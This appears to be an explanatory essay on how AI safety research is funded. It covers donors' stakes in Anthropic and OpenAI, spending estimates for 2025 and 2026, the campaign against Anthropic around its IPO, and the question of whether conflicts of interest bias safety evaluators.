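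Nobody has measured that effect. Tallinn was aware of it when he invested in Anthropic. He told Semafor that a safety-focused company was a great thing but also "proliferation".

Anthropic has done some of what its donors hoped. Tallinn says the company held back its first chatbot, Claude, to deal with safety concerns. He called the delay of Mythos the first serious counterexample to his view that companies won't restrain themselves. When Amodei called for a slowdown in September 2026, he also promised to let outside evaluators work inside Anthropic, and Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. A careful competitor can apparently set an example that others follow. No one has yet managed to win by a large margin and then stop, as Hassabis had planned to do.

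### Belief in the benefits

A donor who expects AI to be mostly good can fund both speeding it up and making it safer. Open Philanthropy wrote in 2017 that it expected continued progress in AI to benefit society on the whole, but it also saw some risks that a charity was well placed to reduce. Someone might similarly pay to develop a new drug and to study its side effects.

Goertzel went further, arguing that AGI could cure diseases and greatly extend life, so people who refused to build it out of speculative fear would cause deaths too. He accepted that AGI might wipe out humanity in the worst case, but worried more about malicious people using early versions of it.

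Thiel seems to have moved in Goertzel's direction. His early gifts supported people who thought AGI would probably be fatal unless somebody first solved very hard problems. For years he has also complained that technology advances too slowly, and he now appears to worry more about the people who want to stop it. The *Washington Post* reported that in lectures in 2025 he named Yudkowsky as an example of someone who would halt all science.

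This reason is hard to test by its results, because cheaper software and faster research are already here, while the catastrophe these donors wanted to prevent would happen later or not at all. Several of them also own shares in AI companies, which gives them a financial reason to notice the benefits.

### Profits to give away

Tallinn has described his policy as, roughly, investing in AI and spending the proceeds on safety. He argues that the founders of leading AI companies can easily raise money elsewhere, so refusing them would change little. He also argues that he can give away more when he is richer, and that his gifts are needed most if AI advances quickly, which is also when his shares gain the most.

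The last argument can favour AI shares even when they earn no more than other shares on average. Suppose a donor has $10 million to invest, and fast and slow AI progress are equally likely. Ordinary shares double in value either way. AI shares quadruple if progress is fast and become worthless if it is slow, so they also double on average. Now suppose a dollar of safety research does three times as much good when progress is fast. The ordinary shares then do as much good on average as $40 million would in the slow case:

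0.5 × 3 × 20 + 0.5 × 20 = 40.

The AI shares do as much as $60 million would:

0.5 × 3 × 40 + 0.5 × 0 = 60.

The donor has to weigh this against any harm from the investment. If other investors would have supplied nine-tenths of the money anyway, the $10 million adds only $1 million to capabilities research. The example also assumes that the donor can sell the shares in time and find good safety research to fund.

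The donors' actual profits have varied widely. Vicarious had raised $70 million by early 2015 (Fortune, 2015) and later raised another $50 million in a round led by Khosla Ventures (Vicarious, 2020). Intrinsic, a robotics company owned by Google's parent, bought Vicarious in 2022 for a reported $100 million, so Vicarious's investors as a group probably lost money.

Bankman-Fried's investment in Anthropic was much better, but evidence at his trial indicated that he had made it with FTX customers' money. The people winding up FTX sold the shares in 2024 for about $1.3 billion, more than twice what they had cost, to repay creditors. Safety research got none of the profit, and charities that had counted on the Future Fund suddenly lost their grants. The sale also came before most of Anthropic's growth. At the IPO price, each 1 per cent of Anthropic was worth around $15 billion.

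Grants from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which Tallinn mainly finances, grew from about $16 million in 2022 to $41 million in 2024, and he says this leaves out about half of his philanthropy. But he says cryptocurrency prices are one limit on how much he can give, and until November 2026 he could not easily sell his Anthropic shares. He has admitted that his policy works badly if dangerous AI arrives very soon, because he would still be holding the shares. Anthropic's IPO makes them easier to sell, although early shareholders usually have to wait some months before selling.

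Tallinn's claim that Anthropic would have found the money without him is plausible but not certain. Other companies founded by former OpenAI employees raised venture capital, and he thinks Anthropic might have got a higher valuation. He believes the founders did not want investors who cared mainly about profit to shape their early strategy. But Bankman-Fried's $500 million came in April 2022, months before ChatGPT's release, when technology shares were falling. Anthropic might have struggled to raise that much money quickly from other investors willing to give up their votes.

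The claim also gets weaker when many worried donors rely on it, a criticism Tallinn concedes is fair. He acknowledges that pointing to backers who shared its concerns may have helped Anthropic recruit its first employees.

Wei Dai, a computer engineer known for early work on digital money, declined a chance to invest in Anthropic. He did not want to signal approval of its plans, take part in work that he thought increased the risk of extinction, or become biased in its favour. Tallinn says that the worry about signalling approval made him hesitate too, and that he spoke to Yudkowsky and to MIRI's Nate Soares around the time he invested. Tallinn doesn't think the world would obviously be better if he had refused, though he adds that the difference may still be to come.

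## Does safety research suffer when its donors own AI companies?

Most charitable money for AI safety comes from people who have invested in AI companies. A researcher who depends on that money may hesitate to publish something that would hurt those companies. The money is fairly easy to trace, but showing that anyone has kept quiet because of it is much harder.

### How much people spend on safety research

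Farquhar (2017), in *Changes in funding in the AI safety field*, described a field that had grown quickly since Bostrom published his book *Superintelligence* three years earlier. It was still small. Open Philanthropy's AI safety grants up to then totalled less than $30 million, excluding its grant to OpenAI.

Donors now give far more. The *AI safety funder bulletin*, a digest for people looking for grants, lists amounts that add up to about $550 million for 2025. Many are best guesses, some money may be counted twice when one fund gives to another, and the list covers policy work and training as well as research. *AI safety philanthropic capital* (PierreChuzeville, 2026) starts from $220 million for 2025, counting only what the author calls "strict" AI safety.

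AI developers don't publish what they spend on safety. *Safety Spending at Scale*, an online analysis, estimates that they spent $400 million to $700 million in 2025, including on tests of dangerous abilities and research on what happens inside a model. This estimate is little more than a guess. The same analysis puts donors' spending on safety at $150 million to $250 million.

Governments fund safety research mainly through research grants and national institutes that test AI models. Britain's AI Security Institute started in 2023 with £100 million and reportedly had an annual budget of about £66 million by 2025. Canada promised its institute C$50 million over five years, and the American one received about $10 million in 2024. A total of $100 million to $200 million for all governments in 2025 seems plausible, but nobody appears to have added it up properly.

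| Source of money, 2025 | Low estimate | High estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Donors | $150 million | $550 million |
| Developers' own safety work | $400 million | $700 million |
| Governments | $100 million | $200 million |
| Total | $650 million | $1,450 million |

OpenAI's costs alone were $34 billion that year, so worldwide spending on safety was between 2 and 4 per cent of what that one developer spent. Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Oracle spent about $106 billion on property and equipment in a single quarter of 2025, or $423 billion a year at that pace. Safety spending was between 0.15 and 0.34 per cent of that annual figure. The comparison with OpenAI leaves out every other developer, while the one with the five large companies includes data centres that have little to do with developing AI. The ratio of safety spending to all spending on AI development is probably somewhere between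 the two.

The bulletin's estimates of what donors expect to give in 2026 add up to about $1.8 billion, more than three times as much as in 2025. In their latest reported quarter, the same five companies spent about $1.8 billion on property and equipment every 17 hours.

### Where the donors' money comes from

Coefficient Giving supplied nearly three-quarters of the donors' money in the bulletin's list for 2025, most of it from Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna. According to Protos' *Viral report alleges Anthropic’s AI safety watchdog conflicted*, *Forbes* estimated that they have donated Anthropic shares amounting to up to 0.8 per cent of the company, which would be worth about $12 billion at the IPO price. Moskovitz says all the shares are in their foundation and bring him no personal benefit.

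Several other safety donors invested in Anthropic early. The backers of its first funding round included Moskovitz, Jaan Tallinn, Eric Schmidt and the Center for Emerging Risk Research, a Swiss non-profit now called Macroscopic.

| Funder | Grants in 2025 | Expected in 2026 | Connection to AI companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $400 million | $1 billion | main donors' foundation holds Anthropic shares |
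| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $350 million | advises many donors, so hard to tell |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million | $30 million | Tallinn owns Anthropic shares |
| Macroscopic | $30 million | $100 million | invested in Anthropic in 2021 |
| Schmidt Sciences | $10 million | $20 million | Schmidt ran Google and invested in Anthropic in 2021 |
| OpenAI Foundation | none | $250 million | owns a large stake in OpenAI |

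Funds backed by those four early investors provided more than four-fifths of the bulletin's total for 2025. Schmidt and Macroscopic may have sold their shares since. Schmidt's foundation also pays for research meant to make AI more capable.

Far more money could come from Anthropic's seven founders, who have pledged to give away 80 per cent of their wealth. In January 2026, Fortune (2026) estimated each founder's wealth at about $3.7 billion, which made the pledges worth about $21 billion. After the IPO, NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026) reported that each founder's stake was worth more than $20 billion, which made the pledges worth at least $112 billion. The pledges are reportedly not legally binding, and the founders don't appear to have promised any particular share to safety research.

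Anthropic's 5,300 employees also hold shares, which NPR valued at $232 billion. About half take part in a programme in which Anthropic matches the shares they pledge to charity, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Anthropic commits 5 percent of its stock*. In February, before the IPO, the company let current and former staff sell up to $6 billion worth of shares. According to Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?*, much of the giving is likely to reach charities connected with effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible with each donation and has long supported AI safety.

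In October Anthropic also promised 5 per cent of its shares, worth about $75 billion at the IPO price, to a new Public Benefit Fund. Together with the founders' pledges and the matching programme, this would commit roughly 20 per cent of the company to public purposes, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic to commit 5% stake to new ‘public benefit fund’*. Safety research may get little of the fund's money, because Anthropic regards that research as part of its business and will keep it there, according to Business Today's *Anthropic commits 5% of its shares to public benefit fund*. The company says the fund might, for example, give money to charities or to particular groups of people. Anthropic will own the fund outright and has not yet said who will govern it.

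OpenAI's wealth reaches safety research through the OpenAI Foundation. In *Update on the OpenAI Foundation*, its chair, Bret Taylor, promised that it would spend at least $1 billion within a year on medicine, jobs, community programmes and "AI resilience", which includes children's safety, the safety of AI models and protection against biological threats. The bulletin's figure of $250 million for 2026 is an estimate of the safety part. Taylor wants some of it to support independent tests of AI models, although the foundation's fortune depends on how well OpenAI's models sell. An OpenAI co-founder, Wojciech Zaremba, runs the resilience programme. The foundation's head of life sciences came from Coefficient Giving. The Next Web's *The OpenAI Foundation plans to spend at least $1 billion this year* described this hire as a sign that people worried about catastrophic AI risk were helping OpenAI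 give away its money.

PierreChuzeville modelled what might happen as these fortunes become easier to spend. In the main scenario, the money available for safety research rises from $410 million in 2027 to $6.84 billion in 2028, but the field can responsibly use only $920 million that year because it has too few trained people and organisations. PierreChuzeville warns that this is a scenario, not a forecast. The model came out in July, before Anthropic's IPO.

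### What a fall in share prices would do

Such giving would closely follow the stock market. For example, if each founder's stake was worth $20 billion at $97.17, the closing price on the first day of trading, the seven founders have pledged about 1.15 billion shares. If they give away 5 per cent of these each year and a tenth of that goes to safety research, the field gets about 5.8 million shares a year.

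| Share price | Value of all pledged shares | Yearly grants for safety research |
|---|---|---|
| $123.00 | $142 billion | $709 million |
| $97.17 | $112 billion | $560 million |
| $78.00 | $90 billion | $450 million |
| $48.60 | $56 billion | $280 million |
| $20.00 | $23 billion | $115 million |

The actual share price rose from about $78 on 24 November 2026 to $123 on 3 December, which would have added $52 billion to the pledges. If the price fell to half its first-day close, the yearly grants would fall from $560 million to $280 million. The founders could keep giving $560 million a year by donating twice as many shares, but the shares would then run out sooner.

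If AI shares crashed, other donors would probably lose money at the same time, since Moskovitz's foundation, Good Ventures, and Tallinn both own Anthropic shares, and the OpenAI Foundation would also be hurt. *How I hope the EA community will respond to the AI bubble*, an essay from late 2025, predicts that AI shares will crash but that charitable funding won't run out. Protos' account of Good Ventures' tax filing gives the prediction about funding some support. The foundation had $10.1 billion in assets and owned shares in hundreds of companies, so a fall in one company's price would not ruin it, though a fall across the whole stock market would hurt it more.

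The damage a crash would do to safety research depends on its cause. If investors had decided that AGI was decades away, researchers would have less money but more time to do their work. If an AI system had caused a disaster, their grants would shrink just when the research was most urgent.

### The campaign against Anthropic

On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, critics published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. They wrote that Anthropic warns about AI that improves itself "yet races to build it first", and that it uses its reputation for safety to attract investors and staff while weakening its safety promises. They concluded that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company". Mint's *Anthropic is not a safe AI company* reported that Anthropic had dropped one such promise in February, a commitment to pause development unilaterally if its safeguards were inadequate.

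The Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, says in its newsletter that it led the campaign, but wrote in its press release, *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026), that it "joined" a coalition. More than 1,000 people had signed by 24 November, including Nobel laureates, supporters of faster AI development and a co-founder of xAI, a rival of Anthropic.

The Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #86* claims that Anthropic's leadership built most of the AI safety field and "is roughly its sole funder". It argues that researchers avoid criticising the company because they fear losing grants or jobs. The statement does not include this complaint about money.

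The grant data don't support the claim about a sole funder. Moskovitz and Tuna provided most of the money in 2025, Tallinn provided another $35 million or so, and none of them runs Anthropic. Anthropic's leadership doesn't fund Britain's AI Security Institute either. Some of the donors whom Longview advises may work at Anthropic, but Longview's entire $60 million would be only about a ninth of the total.

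It would be accurate to make the weaker claim that people who invested in Anthropic pay for most charitable work on AI safety. Funders also have close personal ties to the company. Holden Karnofsky, Daniela Amodei's husband and the former head of Open Philanthropy, went to work at Anthropic in 2025. The newsletter's claim could also become true later. In PierreChuzeville's main scenario, Anthropic's founders supply 54 per cent of the money available for safety research from 2028.

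The Center for AI Safety has taken money from some of the same people. Open Philanthropy gave it about $5.2 million in 2022 and $4 million in 2023, and organisations connected with Sam Bankman-Fried's FTX gave another $6.5 million. Its current donors are harder to identify. Its director, Dan Hendrycks, became an adviser to xAI in 2023 for one dollar a year, so he has had a tie to a competitor of Anthropic but almost no income from it. The centre's criticism is also some evidence against its own claim, because the centre made it after accepting millions from a foundation whose main donor owned part of Anthropic.

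### A disputed chain of money

In September 2026 the writer Kevin Bass made a more specific accusation about METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models. He claimed that Moskovitz's Anthropic shares help fund METR through his foundation and Coefficient Giving, and that METR's reviews of Anthropic are suspiciously positive. Protos reported the claim but had not checked it. The head of Coefficient Giving replied that the shares did not go to his organisation. METR says it takes no money from AI companies, although they give it free use of their models for testing.

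If a damaging review cut Anthropic's share price by 10 per cent, a 0.8 per cent stake worth $12 billion would lose $1.2 billion, more than Coefficient Giving expects to spend on AI safety in all of 2026. A donor who wanted to give away as much as possible would have a reason to dislike the review, even without any personal profit. This conflict of interest would affect METR's work only if the donor let METR know and METR gave in, and Bass has not shown that either happened.

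According to thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, METR questioned the methods in one of Anthropic's risk reports but agreed that the risk was low. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode published a long list of complaints about Anthropic, including its huge orders for computing and its looser safety policy, and Dario Amodei answered him in detail. Nate Soares signed the November statement, although his organisation, MIRI, had once taken money from Open Philanthropy.

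These examples show that people in the field can criticise Anthropic, but not how many others decided against it. A better test would compare the public comments of people who depend on Anthropic's investors with those of similar researchers who don't. It would need to cover other developers too, since people may criticise Anthropic less because they think it is more careful.

### When one foundation dominates

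People in AI safety complained about Coefficient Giving's influence long before the IPO, when the foundation was still called Open Philanthropy. If one foundation supplies most of the money, a few of its staff can shape the whole field by deciding which ideas sound promising. Applicants they reject have few other funders to turn to. Researchers may also start choosing projects they expect those staff to like, even if nobody asks them to.

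Grant-makers reply that some safety projects could do harm, for example by publicising a dangerous method, and that with more independent funders, it is more likely that at least one will back such a project by mistake. If each funder has a 10 per cent chance of wrongly approving a harmful project, the chance that at least one of ten funders will approve it is 65 per cent.

The same arithmetic also gives a reason to have more funders. If each funder has a 40 per cent chance of wrongly rejecting a good project, the chance that five independent funders will all reject it is only about 1 per cent. Whether funding a harmful project is a worse mistake than rejecting a good one depends on how many projects are harmful and how much damage they could do. Funders can reduce the risk of backing harmful projects by sharing their concerns about applicants, but this makes them less independent of one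 another.

New funds don't always bring in new donors. Tallinn and Moskovitz are among the first donors to Lightcone Commons, which started in 2026 and is expected to give away about $20 million that year. It chooses projects by the same method as the Survival and Flourishing Fund, but aims to decide faster and more often.

### Safety research that made AI more capable

Critics also say that some safety research speeds up the development it is meant to make safer. The best-documented example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, a way of training AI on people's judgements. In 2017 Paul Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind used it to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip. A person watched about 900 pairs of short clips and chose the one in each pair that looked more like a backflip. A program learned to predict these choices, and the robot practised the movements that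 the program rated highly.

Christiano and his colleagues were working on an important safety problem, which was how to give AI systems goals that people can recognise but can't easily write down as a formula. Their method also made language models much better products. In 2022 OpenAI used it to train a small version of GPT-3, and people preferred its answers to those of the original, which was more than 100 times larger. OpenAI then used the method for ChatGPT, whose success set off the investment boom.

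Open Philanthropy's grant was helping to pay for OpenAI's work when Christiano did the original research. He has since argued that the method was needed for later safety research and had sped up AI only slightly, because companies would soon have found another way to make their models useful. He may be right, but nobody can test how AI would have developed without the method. *Safety Spending at Scale* also counts the method as part of developers' safety work, so some of the $400 million to $700 million pays for better products.

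### Why researchers accept the money and the access

Safety groups that refused money from everyone with a financial stake in AI companies would have little left. Governments spend much less on safety research than the five large technology companies spend in a day, and few other rich donors have taken an interest. The Future of Life Institute is an exception. In 2021 Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency Ethereum, gave it digital coins that it sold for about $665 million. The institute's president and its chair, Max Tegmark, signed the statement against Anthropic. That fits the idea that independent money makes criticism easier, though Buterin may have chosen the institute because it was already outspoken.

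Anthropic has also given $40 million to Public First Action, which campaigns for stronger AI safety rules, according to Hindustan Times' *Why Anthropic doubled its AI policy funding to $40 million*. Anthropic does not allow the group to spend the money on election candidates. The campaign may be good for the public, but the group would find it awkward to demand rules that such a large donor opposed.

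Many researchers also need access to the leading models. Anyone can study a model that its developer has released for free download, but the most capable ones are usually available only through the companies that made them. An evaluator has to talk to a developer's staff and read its internal records to learn how it trains and supervises its systems. In September 2026 Anthropic agreed to give METR this kind of access for eight weeks. METR would probably find that access hard to replace if Anthropic did not renew the agreement, so an evaluator that refuses a company's money can still depend on the company for access.

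### Studies of industry funding

Research on industry funding in AI mostly measures how common it is. In 2021 Mohamed Abdalla and Moustafa Abdalla examined the funding of AI faculty at four leading North American universities. More than half of those whose funding sources they could find had received money from large technology companies. The study did not test whether the money changed what the professors published. A 2023 study in *Science* found that about 70 per cent of new AI PhDs in North America went to work in industry in 2020, up from 21 per cent in 2004. University researchers may therefore be careful not to offend a company they could one day work for, even if they don't take its money.

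Medicine has better evidence, because many teams test similar drugs and others can compare their results. A review published by the Cochrane organisation in 2017 found that studies paid for by a product's maker were 34 per cent more likely to reach favourable conclusions than other studies. In 1998 Deborah Barnes and Lisa Bero found a much larger difference among 106 reviews of the health effects of passive smoking. Of the 31 reviews written by people with ties to the tobacco industry, 29 concluded that passive smoking was not harmful, compared with 10 of the other 75.

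These findings apply most directly when an AI company pays for tests of its own model, much as a drug maker pays for a trial. They apply less well to a grant from a foundation that owns AI shares among many other investments, because the foundation doesn't sell the product and often supports work that could hurt the company that does. Safety donors may also create the opposite bias. Someone who believes AI could kill everyone is more likely to fund research on that danger, so a researcher may gain more from an alarming result than a reassuring one.

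Medical journals reduced one kind of bias by refusing to publish trials that researchers had not registered before they began, which made disappointing results harder to hide. AI developers and evaluators could similarly announce each test in advance and agree to publish the result whatever it was. This would make unfavourable results much harder to hide, though funders could still influence the choice of tests.
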